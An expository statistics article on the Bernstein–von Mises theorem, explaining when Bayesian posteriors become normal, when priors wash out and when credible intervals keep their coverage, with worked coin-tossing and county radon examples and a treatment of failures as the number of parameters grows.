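# When the Bernstein–von Mises theorem fails for machine-learning models

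## What the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees

Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if a model is smooth and has a fixed number of parameters, the probability distribution that a Bayesian analyst reports for those parameters approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. This normal distribution is centred on the parameter value that fits the data best, and its width depends on the model and the amount of data. It does not depend on the analyst's starting assumptions, so two people who began with different opinions end up with nearly the same answer. An interval to which they assign 95% probability contains the true value in about 95% of repetitions of the experiment.

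That last property belongs to frequentist statistics, which treats the parameter as a fixed unknown number and judges a method by how often it would be right over repeated datasets. The theorem is therefore the usual justification for reading Bayesian error bars the way a frequentist would. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2024) gives this as the reason the theorem is important.

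Machine-learning models often break the theorem's conditions. A neural network may have more weights than training examples, different weights can produce the same function, and few people believe the model includes the exact distribution that generated the data. Any such model raises separate questions about whether the prior stops mattering, whether the posterior becomes normal, and whether credible intervals contain the true value as often as their stated probability implies.

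### A coin and two priors

Take a coin with an unknown probability $\theta$ of landing heads. A Bayesian analyst starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over $\theta$ chosen before any toss. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed tosses, regarded as a function of $\theta$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution of $\theta$ given the data:

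$$\pi(\theta \mid X) \propto p(X \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta).$$

For coins the convenient priors are the Beta distributions. Beta$(a,b)$ has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and $k$ heads in $n$ tosses have a likelihood proportional to $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, so the posterior is Beta$(a+k,\,b+n-k)$. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, write its mean as a weighted average:

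$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n} = w\,\frac{k}{n} + (1-w)\,\frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{a+b+n}.$$

Here $k/n$ is the *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE), the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable, and $a/(a+b)$ is the prior mean. The *shrinkage factor* $w$ is the share of the estimate that comes from the data.

Suppose the coin shows 60% heads. One analyst uses a flat Beta(1,1) prior. Another uses a Beta(20,20) prior, which is concentrated near 50% heads and counts as much as 40 earlier tosses.

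| Tosses | Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(1,1) | 0.583 | 0.137 | 0.83 |
| 10 | Beta(20,20) | 0.520 | 0.070 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | Beta(1,1) | 0.59998 | 0.00490 | 0.9998 |
| 10,000 | Beta(20,20) | 0.59960 | 0.00489 | 0.9960 |

After ten tosses, the analysts' posteriors differ in both location and spread. After ten thousand, their means differ by about 0.0004, less than a tenth of a posterior standard deviation. The gap between the means shrinks like $1/n$ and the standard deviation only like $1/\sqrt n$, so the disagreement becomes negligible relative to the remaining uncertainty. This disappearance of the prior's influence is called *prior washout*.

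A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. After six heads in ten tosses, the central interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83 under the flat prior and from 0.38 to 0.66 under a Beta(20,20) prior.

*Coverage* is the proportion of intervals that contain the true value $\theta_0$ when we hold $\theta_0$ fixed, draw the data repeatedly, and compute an interval from each draw. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) stress that coverage is a property of the technique, not of any single interval, and that it can depend on the true value. They warn that 95% credible intervals can have zero coverage at some true values.

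The stubborn analyst's 95% intervals at $n=10$ are an example of this. If the coin is fair, every outcome from zero to ten heads gives an interval containing 0.5, so coverage is 100%. If $\theta_0 = 0.9$, even ten heads out of ten give an interval whose upper end is near 0.73, so coverage is zero.

### Statement and history

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent observations from a distribution $P_{\theta_0}$ in a family with a $d$-dimensional parameter, where $d$ stays fixed. The *Fisher information* $I(\theta_0)$ is the $d \times d$ matrix that measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood of one observation curves at $\theta_0$. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Write $\Pi(\cdot \mid X_1,\dots,X_n)$ for the posterior and $\hat\theta_n$ for the MLE. Under the conditions in the next subsection,

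$$d_{TV}\Big(\Pi(\cdot \mid X_1,\dots,X_n),\; N\big(\hat\theta_n,\, I(\theta_0)^{-1}/n\big)\Big) \longrightarrow 0 \quad \text{in probability}.$$

The convergence is in probability because the posterior depends on the data and is therefore random. For any positive tolerance, the probability that the posterior differs from the normal distribution by more than that tolerance goes to zero as the sample size grows.

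For the coin, $I(\theta) = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, and the limiting distribution is $N(k/n,\ \theta_0(1-\theta_0)/n)$. With $\theta_0 = 0.6$ and ten thousand tosses, its standard deviation is 0.0049, as in the table. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) plots the same update from a Beta(2,2) prior, with the posterior and the normal curve merging as observations accumulate.

The theorem began with the coin case, which Laplace proved in 1774 for a uniform prior, as Castillo (2024) recounts in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) dates Sergei Bernstein's contribution to 1911, *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024) dates it to 1917, and both date Richard von Mises's to 1931. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (2013) calls the attribution to them "not quite appropriate"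 because Laplace's disciple Bienaymé had the multivariate version in 1834. Joseph Doob gave the first formal proof in 1949. Lucien Le Cam published a version in 1953. His approach, as simplified in Aad van der Vaart's 1998 textbook, supplies the smoothness and testing conditions in use today.

### What each condition does

The observations must be independent, and the model must be *well-specified*, meaning that the observations come from it. The log-likelihood is a sum over observations, and independence lets the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem apply to that sum. The covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient determines how much the MLE varies from one data set to the next, and the expected curvature determines how wide the posterior is. These two matrices are equal when the model is well-specified, and correct coverage depends on that equality.

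The true value $\theta_0$ must stay fixed as $n$ grows and lie in the interior of the parameter space. Suppose a physical constraint forces a normal mean to be non-negative, and the true mean is exactly zero. With a flat prior on the allowed range, the posterior is a normal curve truncated at zero. More data make the posterior narrower but do not remove the truncation. Brunel (2026) has to treat this boundary case separately in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*. A true value that changes with $n$ causes a different problem. If a coin's heads probability is $3/n$, then $n$ tosses yield about three heads whether $n$ is 100 or 10,000, so the posterior keeps the skewed shape that so few heads produce.

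Smoothness enters through *differentiability in quadratic mean*. There must be a vector-valued function $\dot\ell_\theta(x)$, the *score*, such that as $h \to 0$

$$\int \Big(\sqrt{p_{\theta+h}} - \sqrt{p_\theta} - \tfrac12 h^T \dot\ell_\theta \sqrt{p_\theta}\Big)^2 dx = o(\|h\|^2).$$

The condition requires the square root of the density to have a good linear approximation in $\theta$, on average over $x$. This is much weaker than the older textbook condition, reproduced in Sosa and colleagues, that the log-density have three derivatives with a bound on the third. The double-exponential density $\tfrac12 e^{-|x-\theta|}$ has a kink at $x=\theta$ but still satisfies the weaker condition, because averaging over $x$ smooths out the kink.

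The uniform distribution on $[0,\theta]$ does not meet the theorem's conditions, because its upper endpoint depends on the parameter. Sosa and colleagues derive the posterior for this model under a Pareto prior (a power law with a lower limit). Once the largest observation exceeds the prior's lower limit, the posterior density is zero below that observation, jumps up there, and then decays. The jump remains however large $n$ gets, and the posterior's width shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

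Brunel shows that concavity can replace most of the smoothness assumptions. If the log-likelihood and the log-prior are both concave, the theorem requires little more than a twice-differentiable *expected* log-likelihood with positive curvature at $\theta_0$.

The Fisher information must be invertible, because otherwise the limit $N(\hat\theta_n, I(\theta_0)^{-1}/n)$ does not exist. Suppose the distribution of the observations depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through its mean, $\alpha+\beta$. The likelihood is then constant along every line where $\alpha+\beta$ is fixed, so the posterior along such a line is proportional to the prior, however large $n$ becomes.

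Curvature at $\theta_0$ is a local matter, and something else has to keep the posterior away from distant parameter values that might fit almost as well. In Castillo's statement this is a condition about tests. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there must be functions $\varphi_n$ of the data, with values between 0 and 1, such that

$$E_{\theta_0}\varphi_n \to 0, \qquad \sup_{\|\theta-\theta_0\|>\varepsilon} E_\theta(1-\varphi_n) \to 0.$$

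A value of 1 means "reject $\theta_0$". The test must rarely reject $\theta_0$ when it is true and rarely accept it when the truth lies more than $\varepsilon$ away. For the coin, the test can reject when the share of heads is more than $\varepsilon/2$ from $\theta_0$; Chebyshev's inequality then bounds both error probabilities by $1/(n\varepsilon^2)$. In a smooth model on a closed and bounded parameter set, suitable tests exist if the parameter is *identifiable*, meaning that different values always give different data distributions. On an unbounded set, identifiability may not be enough, because parameters farther and farther from $\theta_0$ could generate data that look more and more like data from $\theta_0$.

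The last condition, and the only one on the prior, is that its density must be continuous and positive at $\theta_0$. A prior that is uniform on $[0, 0.5]$ excludes $\theta_0=0.6$, so its posterior concentrates near 0.5 however much data there is. The density at $\theta_0$ can be arbitrarily small as long as it is positive. The Beta(20,20) density is about 5 at $\theta=0.5$ and about 0.00000002 at $\theta=0.9$, and the limit holds for either value of $\theta_0$, though it may take more data to approach at 0.9.

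### Why the theorem holds

The proof looks at the neighbourhood of $\theta_0$ through a magnifying glass. Write $\theta = \theta_0 + h/\sqrt n$, so that moderate values of $h$ correspond to distances of order $1/\sqrt n$. Smoothness then gives the expansion

$$\log \prod_{i=1}^n \frac{p_{\theta_0+h/\sqrt n}(X_i)}{p_{\theta_0}(X_i)} = h^T \Delta_n - \tfrac12\, h^T I(\theta_0) h + o_P(1), \qquad \Delta_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n \dot\ell_{\theta_0}(X_i),$$

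where $o_P(1)$ stands for a remainder that tends to zero in probability. The name for this property is *local asymptotic normality*. The linear term is random, and by the central limit theorem $\Delta_n$ is approximately $N(0, I(\theta_0))$. The quadratic term settles down to a constant by the law of large numbers. In a model with three derivatives it is easy to see why nothing else survives: the cubic remainder is a sum of $n$ terms of size $(h/\sqrt n)^3$, which comes to order $1/\sqrt n$.

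The log-likelihood is a sum of $n$ terms, while the log-prior is a single term that does not grow with $n$. A continuous prior density hardly changes over a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$, so $\pi(\theta_0 + h/\sqrt n) \approx \pi(\theta_0)$, and this constant cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

In the coin example, the Beta(20,20) prior is flat enough at $n = 10{,}000$, where moving one standard deviation of the MLE up from 0.6 lowers the prior density by roughly 8%. It is not flat enough at $n = 10$, where the standard deviation is 0.155 and moving up by that much lowers the density by a factor of about 140.

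Without the prior factor, the posterior density of $h$ is proportional to $\exp(h^T\Delta_n - \tfrac12 h^T I(\theta_0) h)$. Completing the square gives the density of $N(I(\theta_0)^{-1}\Delta_n,\ I(\theta_0)^{-1})$. Under the usual regularity conditions the MLE satisfies $\sqrt n(\hat\theta_n - \theta_0) = I(\theta_0)^{-1}\Delta_n + o_P(1)$, so in terms of $\theta$ the posterior is centred at $\hat\theta_n$ with variance $I(\theta_0)^{-1}/n$.

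All of this concerns the magnified neighbourhood. The proof uses the tests to show that the posterior probability outside it vanishes. In Brunel's concave setting, the tests are unnecessary. There the rescaled negative log-likelihood, apart from its linear term, is close to a quadratic bowl on a large ball. A convex function that has risen by the edge of the ball must keep rising at least linearly beyond it, so the tails carry almost no probability.

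### From the posterior to coverage

Take $d=1$ and the interval between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the posterior. Because the posterior is close to a normal distribution in total variation, its percentage points are close to the normal ones, and the interval is

$$\hat\theta_n \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n I(\theta_0)}} + o_P\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The 95% credible interval contains $\theta_0$ when $\sqrt{nI(\theta_0)}\,|\hat\theta_n-\theta_0|$ is at most 1.96, up to a vanishing error. Under classical theory, $\sqrt{nI(\theta_0)}\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta_0)$ is approximately standard normal over repeated data sets, so the probability that the interval contains $\theta_0$ tends to 95%.

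That argument involves two normal distributions, the posterior distribution of $\theta$ around $\hat\theta_n$ and the sampling distribution of $\hat\theta_n$ around $\theta_0$. The coverage is correct because both have variance $1/(nI(\theta_0))$. With several parameters, the same reasoning works for each coordinate and for any fixed linear combination of coordinates.

The coverage guarantee applies to sets with a regular form, such as intervals between fixed percentiles of the posterior, or a fixed region rescaled by the Fisher information and centred on the MLE. It can fail for other sets. For example, deleting the single point 0.6 from the usual interval leaves its posterior probability unchanged, but the resulting set never covers the true value for a coin whose heads probability is 0.6.

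### How much data the theorem asks for

The theorem fixes $d$ and sends $n$ to infinity. It does not state that there must be far more data than parameters, though people often cite it as if it did. Because $n/d$ eventually passes any bound in this limit, "far more data than parameters" is a reasonable rule of thumb for an analyst with one data set of one size. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and how large $n$ has to be depends on the model, the prior and $\theta_0$. If $d$ grows with $n$, the fixed-$d$ theorem no longer applies, and Katsevich points out that how fast $d$ can grow before normality fails varies from model to model.

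In smooth models with few parameters, the theorem's approximation can become accurate at moderate sample sizes. *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) puts the number at several hundred to several thousand observations, based on numerical simulation. A confident prior centred far from the true value requires many more. In the earlier example of a Beta(20,20) prior and a coin with $\theta_0 = 0.9$, coverage was zero at ten tosses. It is about 65% at a thousand tosses and about 92% at ten thousand, where the prior still lowers the posterior mean by 0.0016, half a posterior standard deviation. The shortfall becomes negligible only after something like a million tosses, even though the model has just one parameter and meets every condition of the theorem. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* cautions more generally that gaps between credible and confidence sets may persist in finite samples when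 the prior is informative.

### Four claims that can come apart

Short accounts of the theorem tend to run four claims together.

1. The posterior *concentrates* on the truth: for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability it gives to values more than $\varepsilon$ from $\theta_0$ tends to zero.
2. The posterior becomes *normal*.
3. The prior *washes out*: posteriors from different priors converge to each other in total variation.
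4. Credible intervals have *correct coverage* at $\theta_0$.

All four hold under the theorem's conditions, which is probably why people stop distinguishing them, but proofs treat them separately. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) gives separate sufficient conditions for concentration, normality and coverage. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* assumes concentration, which one must check before concluding normality.

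Credible intervals can have correct coverage even when the posterior is not close to normal. In the uniform model on $[0,\theta]$, let $m$ be the largest of $n$ observations and $a$ the exponent of the Pareto prior. The posterior probability that $\theta$ exceeds $t$ is $(m/t)^{a+n}$ for $t \ge m$. The central 95% interval therefore contains $\theta_0$ exactly when $(m/\theta_0)^{a+n}$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975. Over repeated data, $(m/\theta_0)^n$ is uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$, and the effect of $a$ vanishes as $n$ grows, so coverage tends to 95%. The posterior concentrates, but its shape is never normal. The survey *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) places such cases in a wider family in which the rescaled posterior converges to a fixed shape, which is normal for regular models.

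A normal posterior is not evidence that the prior's influence has become negligible. For example, with a single observation from $N(\theta,1)$ and a $N(0, 0.25)$ prior on $\theta$, the posterior is exactly normal, but the prior mean gets 80% of the weight in the posterior mean.

Concentration is the weakest of the four properties and the easiest to read too much into. It concerns the absolute distance between the posterior and $\theta_0$, whereas coverage depends on that distance measured in posterior standard deviations. A posterior can converge to $\theta_0$ while staying several of its own standard deviations away. David Freedman showed that with infinitely many unknown means, credible sets can fail even though the posterior concentrates. Washout and normality together do not guarantee coverage either, since both can hold in a misspecified model, the case Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012)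 analyse in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*.

### Coverage averaged over the prior

One guarantee about credible sets needs none of this machinery. Suppose that nature really does draw $\theta$ from the prior $\pi$ and then draws the data $X$ from $P_\theta$. Let $C(X)$ be any set with posterior probability 95%. Then

$$\int P_\theta\big(\theta \in C(X)\big)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \;=\; P\big(\theta \in C(X)\big) \;=\; E\big[\,\Pi(C(X) \mid X)\,\big] \;=\; 0.95.$$

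The left side is coverage at $\theta$, averaged over the prior. The middle step conditions on the data, and the last uses the definition of a 95% credible set. The identity holds exactly for all $n$ and $d$, including $d > n$, and requires neither smoothness nor a normal limit. Even the set with the deleted point satisfies it. Heinrich and colleagues prove it for counting experiments by exchanging a sum and an integral, and note that it extends to several parameters if one averages over all of them.

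Averaging coverage over the prior can hide poor coverage at the true parameter value. With the Beta(20,20) prior and ten tosses, coverage is 100% at $\theta_0=0.5$ and zero at $\theta_0=0.9$, yet the average is exactly 95%. The zero barely affects the average because 0.9 lies more than five prior standard deviations from 0.5 and receives almost no weight.

The usefulness of the identity therefore depends on what the prior represents. If a mint produces coins whose heads probabilities follow Beta(20,20), an inspector who tests thousands of them will find that 95% of the intervals are right, and may not care which coins account for the misses. If the prior is a mathematical convenience, the average doesn't describe a real population. Heinrich and colleagues make a similar point about using a flat prior to estimate the rate of a physical process. They call the averaged result "of academic rather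 than practical interest" because a flat prior gives most of the weight to enormous rates, while physicists mostly care about small ones. In the simplest version of their experiment, the coverage of the 90% upper limit drops from about 98% to 90% as the true rate passes 3.89 and never falls below 90%, a pattern that the average alone would not show.

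## Many unknown means: when the number of parameters grows with the data

In the theorem, the number of parameters $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. To see what happens when $d$ grows as well, suppose a survey measures household radon in $d$ counties, with $n$ measurements per county, each with variance $\sigma_0^2$. The sample mean $\bar y_i$ for county $i$ has distribution $N(\theta_i, \sigma^2)$, where $\theta_i$ is the county's true mean relative to a national reference level and $\sigma^2 = \sigma_0^2/n$. The analyst gives the $\theta_i$ independent $N(0,\tau^2)$ priors.

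In this model the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic in the means, and the MLE, the vector $\bar y$, is exactly normal for every $n$ and $d$. The usual proof has to establish both properties approximately, but here they hold exactly, so any failure must come from the prior. Under a flat prior ($\tau=\infty$) the posterior is exactly $N(\bar y, \sigma^2 I_d)$, where $I_d$ is the identity matrix, and every 95% interval has exactly 95% coverage, even with a million means. Analysts still use informative priors because a prior that describes the means reasonably well makes the estimates more accurate.

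### The posterior for one mean

Bayes' rule adds the log-likelihood and the log-prior. Completing the square in $\theta$ gives

$$-\frac{(\bar y-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\theta^2}{2\tau^2} \;=\; -\frac{(\theta-w\bar y)^2}{2w\sigma^2}+\text{constant}, \qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2},$$

where the constant does not involve $\theta$. The posterior is therefore $N(w\bar y,\, w\sigma^2)$. As with the coin, $w$ is the shrinkage factor, and here it also multiplies the variance. If the true means follow the prior, the expected squared error per mean is $w\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for the MLE.

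With $\tau$ fixed, $1-w$ is about $\sigma_0^2/(n\tau^2)$ and goes to zero as $n$ grows. Each mean's posterior then approaches $N(\bar y_i,\sigma^2)$, as in the theorem, no matter how many other means there are.

### Small errors add up across coordinates

The joint posterior is more demanding. In 2010 the statistician Iain Johnstone showed that, when all the true means are zero, the total variation distance between the joint posterior and $N(\bar y,\sigma^2 I_d)$ tends to zero if and only if

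$$\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\longrightarrow 0 .$$

One way to see where the $\sqrt d$ comes from is to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of discrepancy between distributions that adds up over independent coordinates. Between the posterior and the theorem's normal distribution it equals

$$\tfrac12\Big[d\,(w-1-\log w)+(1-w)^2\,\frac{\|\bar y\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big].$$

The first term arises because the posterior is slightly too narrow, and the second because it is slightly off-centre. When $w$ is close to 1, $w-1-\log w$ is about $(1-w)^2/2$. When the true means are zero, $\|\bar y\|^2/\sigma^2$ is about $d$. The divergence is then about $\tfrac34 d(1-w)^2$, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. Since $1-w$ is close to $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the distance goes to zero when $\sqrt d\,\sigma^2/\tau^2$ does.

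An example with $w = 0.99$ and a million means, all truly zero, shows how the joint distributions separate when the condition fails. Each marginal posterior has a standard deviation only half a percent below $\sigma$. But the squared distance $\|\theta-\bar y\|^2/\sigma^2$ has mean 1,000,000 and standard deviation about 1,400 under the theorem's normal distribution, while its mean under the posterior is about 990,100. The probability that it falls below 995,000 is above 99.9% under the posterior and below 0.1% under the normal distribution. The gap between the two means grows like $d$ and the standard deviations grow like $\sqrt d$, so the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation grows like $\sqrt d$.

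Non-zero true means make matters worse, because the prior pulls a large mean further than a small one. Since $\|\bar y\|^2$ is about $\|\theta_0\|^2+d\sigma^2$, the divergence gains a term $(1-w)^2\|\theta_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the posterior approaches the normal distribution only if we also have

$$\frac{\sigma\,\|\theta_0\|}{\tau^2}\longrightarrow 0 .$$

If each true mean is about as large as the prior standard deviation, then $\|\theta_0\|$ is about $\tau\sqrt d$ and the requirement becomes $\sqrt d\,\sigma/\tau\to0$, which means $d/n\to0$ when $\tau$ and $\sigma_0$ are fixed. If all the true means are zero, $d$ can grow almost as fast as $n^2$. The table shows the approximate total variation distance at $w=0.99$.

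| Number of means | True means all zero | True means of size $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Bontemps (2010), in *Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors*, proves that the same two conditions, together with $\sigma/\tau\to0$, are sufficient for the posterior to become normal in regression with up to as many regressors as observations. With $n$ regressors for $n$ observations, a fixed noise level and a bounded regression function, the posterior still becomes normal if the prior standard deviation grows faster than $n^{1/4}$. A normal limit is therefore possible with as many parameters as data points, but the analyst needs a prior that gets wider as the data accumulate.

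Bontemps also explains the difficulty in terms of the proof. With $d$ fixed, the prior density is roughly constant on the small region that holds nearly all the posterior probability. In high dimensions that region is no longer small, since a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate puts most of its probability at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from its centre. Some priors that give the best possible rate of estimation are not flat enough for the theorem to apply.

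### The coverage of a single interval

Joint normality is a strong requirement, and a reader of the radon survey may only want an interval for one county. The 95% credible interval is $w\bar y \pm 1.96\sqrt w\,\sigma$. Write $\bar y=\theta_0+\sigma Z$ with $Z$ standard normal over repeated data. The interval contains $\theta_0$ when

$$\big|w\sigma Z-(1-w)\theta_0\big|\le 1.96\sqrt w\,\sigma .$$

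Dividing by $w\sigma$ and using $(1-w)/w=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the coverage is

$$\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\sigma\theta_0}{\tau^2}+\frac{1.96}{\sqrt w}\Big)-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\sigma\theta_0}{\tau^2}-\frac{1.96}{\sqrt w}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give this formula for a prior with any mean.

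Now let $\tau=\sigma$, so that $w=1/2$ and the prior counts as much as the data. The two arguments become $\theta_0/\sigma\pm2.77$.

| True mean | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| $\sigma$ | 96% |
| $2\sigma$ | 78% |
| $3\sigma$ | 41% |
| $4\sigma$ | 11% |

To average the coverage over the prior, let $\theta_0$ be drawn from $N(0,\sigma^2)$. Then $Z-\theta_0/\sigma$ has variance 2, and it lies within $2.77 = 1.96\sqrt2$ of zero with probability 95%, as the averaging identity requires. About three-quarters of the means drawn from the prior lie within $1.13\sigma$ of zero, where coverage exceeds 95%. Coverage of the rest is below 95%, which brings the average down to 95%.

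The interval is 29% narrower than the ordinary $\bar y\pm1.96\sigma$ for every mean. Near the prior mean, the estimator has little bias, so the interval is still wide enough. Far away, the bias $(1-w)\theta_0$ becomes the main source of error. *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein – von Mises Theorem* (2019) gives the general rule that, for Gaussian priors, credible sets become unreliable once the squared bias exceeds the variance of the estimator. With $w=1/2$, this happens at $\theta_0=\sigma$, just before the coverage drops below 95%.

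More data fix the problem for a single mean. At $w=0.99$, the interval covers the true mean 94.7% of the time, even when that mean is two prior standard deviations from zero. But at the same $w$, the joint posterior for ten thousand such means barely overlaps the theorem's normal distribution, as the table of total variation distances shows. An analyst who checks intervals one by one could easily miss this.

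Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, plots the coverage of a single interval for $\tau=\sigma$ and notes that the groups with the worst coverage are often the ones people care about most, such as counties with high radon or students with low test scores. Analysts usually estimate the prior mean and variance from the groups themselves, a method called *empirical Bayes*. The average coverage across the groups in the survey is then roughly right, but the interval for an outlying county can still have coverage near zero.

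An analyst can use the prior without giving up coverage. John Pratt showed in 1963 how to find the interval with the smallest expected width under the prior among all those with exactly 95% coverage at every true value. A poor prior then makes the interval wider but leaves its coverage unchanged. Hoff applies an extension of this method to radon measurements from 916 households in 82 Minnesota counties. The resulting intervals are narrower than the ordinary ones in 77 counties, and the ordinary ones are 30% wider on average. The new intervals are not credible intervals, though, and an analyst who reports them has switched to frequentist inference, using the prior only to choose the procedure.

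### The squared error of the posterior mean

The total squared error, $T=\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$ with $\hat\theta=w\bar y$, is intermediate between one interval and the whole joint distribution. A credible ball for all the means contains every $\theta$ for which $T$ is below some threshold.

Given the data, $T$ is $w\sigma^2$ times a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom. Its posterior mean is $dw\sigma^2$ and its posterior variance is $D=2dw^2\sigma^4$. Over repeated data with the true means fixed, write $\varepsilon=\bar y-\theta_0$. Then

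$$T=(1-w)^2\|\theta_0\|^2-2w(1-w)\,\theta_0^T\varepsilon+w^2\|\varepsilon\|^2 .$$

The first term is squared bias, which stays the same from one data set to the next. The other two terms vary.

Let $F$ be the variance of the squared-bias term when the means follow the prior, and $G$ the sampling variance of the other two terms, averaged over the prior. A short calculation gives

$$F=(1-w)^2D,\qquad G=\big(1-(1-w)^2\big)D,\qquad F+G=D .$$

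The sum follows from the law of total variance. The posterior distribution of $T$ is the same for every data set, so its posterior variance equals its overall variance. That overall variance is the variance of the mean of $T$ given $\theta$ plus the average variance of $T$ given $\theta$. A Bayesian counts $F$ as uncertainty, but for a frequentist, who holds $\theta_0$ fixed, $F$ is an unknown offset that does not average out over repeated experiments.

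If the means follow the prior, $F$ becomes negligible when $w\to1$, however many means there are. This is a weaker requirement than joint normality. In Johnstone's 2010 analysis, the requirement for squared error lies between the stronger one for the joint posterior and the weaker one for single linear combinations of the means. But if the true means do not match the prior, the offset can grow with $d$. If they are all zero, $T$ falls below its posterior mean by about $(1-w)\sqrt{d/2}$ posterior standard deviations, and the ball contains the true means too often. If they are larger than is typical under the prior, it contains them too rarely.

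A small error in the prior is enough for this to matter. Suppose $\sigma=\tau$ and there are 10,000 means whose average square is 5% greater than $\tau^2$. If these means are normally distributed, the separate 95% intervals have an average coverage of 94.7%. The 95% credible ball has a coverage of about 45%. With 10,000 coordinates, the random variation in $T$ is only about 1% of its size, so a 5% error in the prior variance can lower the ball's coverage this much.

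### Freedman's theorem for infinitely many means

David Freedman studied a version with infinitely many means. In *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters* (Freedman, 1999), the sample means have noise variance $1/n$, and the prior variances fall with the index $i$ as

$$\tau_i^2\approx \frac{A}{i^\alpha},\qquad A>0,\ \alpha>1 .$$

Such priors arise naturally when the unknown is a function and $\theta_i$ is the $i$th coefficient in its expansion into components that oscillate faster as $i$ grows. The value of $\alpha$ is 2 for a function modelled as Brownian motion and 4 for one modelled as integrated Brownian motion, which is smoother.

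The shrinkage factor now depends on the coordinate. For $A=1$ and $\alpha=2$ it is $w_i=n/(n+i^2)$. At $n=10{,}000$ this gives 0.99 for the 10th mean, 0.5 for the 100th and 0.01 for the 1,000th. A hundred times more data would move the halfway point to the 1,000th mean, but it would also widen the band of coordinates on which the data and the prior have comparable influence, because the width of that band grows in proportion to $n^{1/\alpha}$. The prior's influence on any fixed coordinate therefore vanishes as $n$ grows, but its influence on the sequence as a whole does not.

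Freedman compares two descriptions of the squared error $T_n=\sum_i(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2$ of the posterior mean. Given the data,

$$T_n=C_n+\sqrt{D_n}\,Z_n ,$$

and over repeated data with $\theta$ fixed,

$$T_n=C_n+\sqrt{F_n}\,U_n(\theta)+\sqrt{G_n}\,V_n .$$

$C_n$ is of order $n^{-1+1/\alpha}$, while $D_n$, $F_n$ and $G_n$ are of order $n^{-2+1/\alpha}$, with limiting constants $D$, $F$ and $G$. The variables $Z_n$ and $V_n$ are approximately standard normal. $U_n(\theta)$ is also approximately standard normal when $\theta$ is drawn from the prior, but for any particular $\theta$ it is a fixed number at each $n$.

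Again $F+G=D$, but now $F$'s share of the total stays constant instead of shrinking to zero. For $\alpha=2$, evaluating Freedman's integrals gives $F:G:D=1:7:8$. The sampling variance of the squared error is therefore seven-eighths of its posterior variance, and the remaining eighth is bias. A 95% credible ball with $\alpha=2$ has limiting coverage of about 96% when $U_n=0$, 99% when $U_n=-2$ and 84% when $U_n=2$.

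The offset $U_n(\theta)$ does not converge as $n$ grows. It depends mainly on the coordinates in the band around $n^{1/\alpha}$, and as this band moves outward, it reaches means that previously had almost no effect. The offset is positive when these means are larger than expected under the prior and negative when they are smaller. Because the band keeps reaching new coordinates, for almost every $\theta$ drawn from the prior, $U_n(\theta)$ exceeds any given bound at some sample sizes and falls below any negative bound at others.

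Dennis Cox had found this failure earlier, in a regression problem with an unknown smooth function observed at $n$ points with noise. *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression* (Cox, 1993) shows that credible regions tend to have more than their nominal coverage, but that, with prior probability 1, the coverage falls below any positive number at infinitely many sample sizes. Freedman credits Cox and uses the sequence of means to make the argument easier to follow. In a 1986 technical report with nearly the same title, Cox describes his hope for a positive result as "false in about the worst possible way" and attributes the failure to bias. The bias is negligible next to the random error when there are finitely many parameters, but has the same order of magnitude when there are infinitely many.

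Cox's proof uses a version of the law of the iterated logarithm, under which the largest swings of the standardized bias grow only like $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$, which is about 2.6 at $n=10^{12}$. For $\alpha=2$, an offset of 2.6 would lower the coverage of a 95% ball to about 78%, and coverage would be higher at most sample sizes. The collapse of coverage to zero is real, but no data set will be large enough to show it if the parameter truly resembles a draw from the prior.

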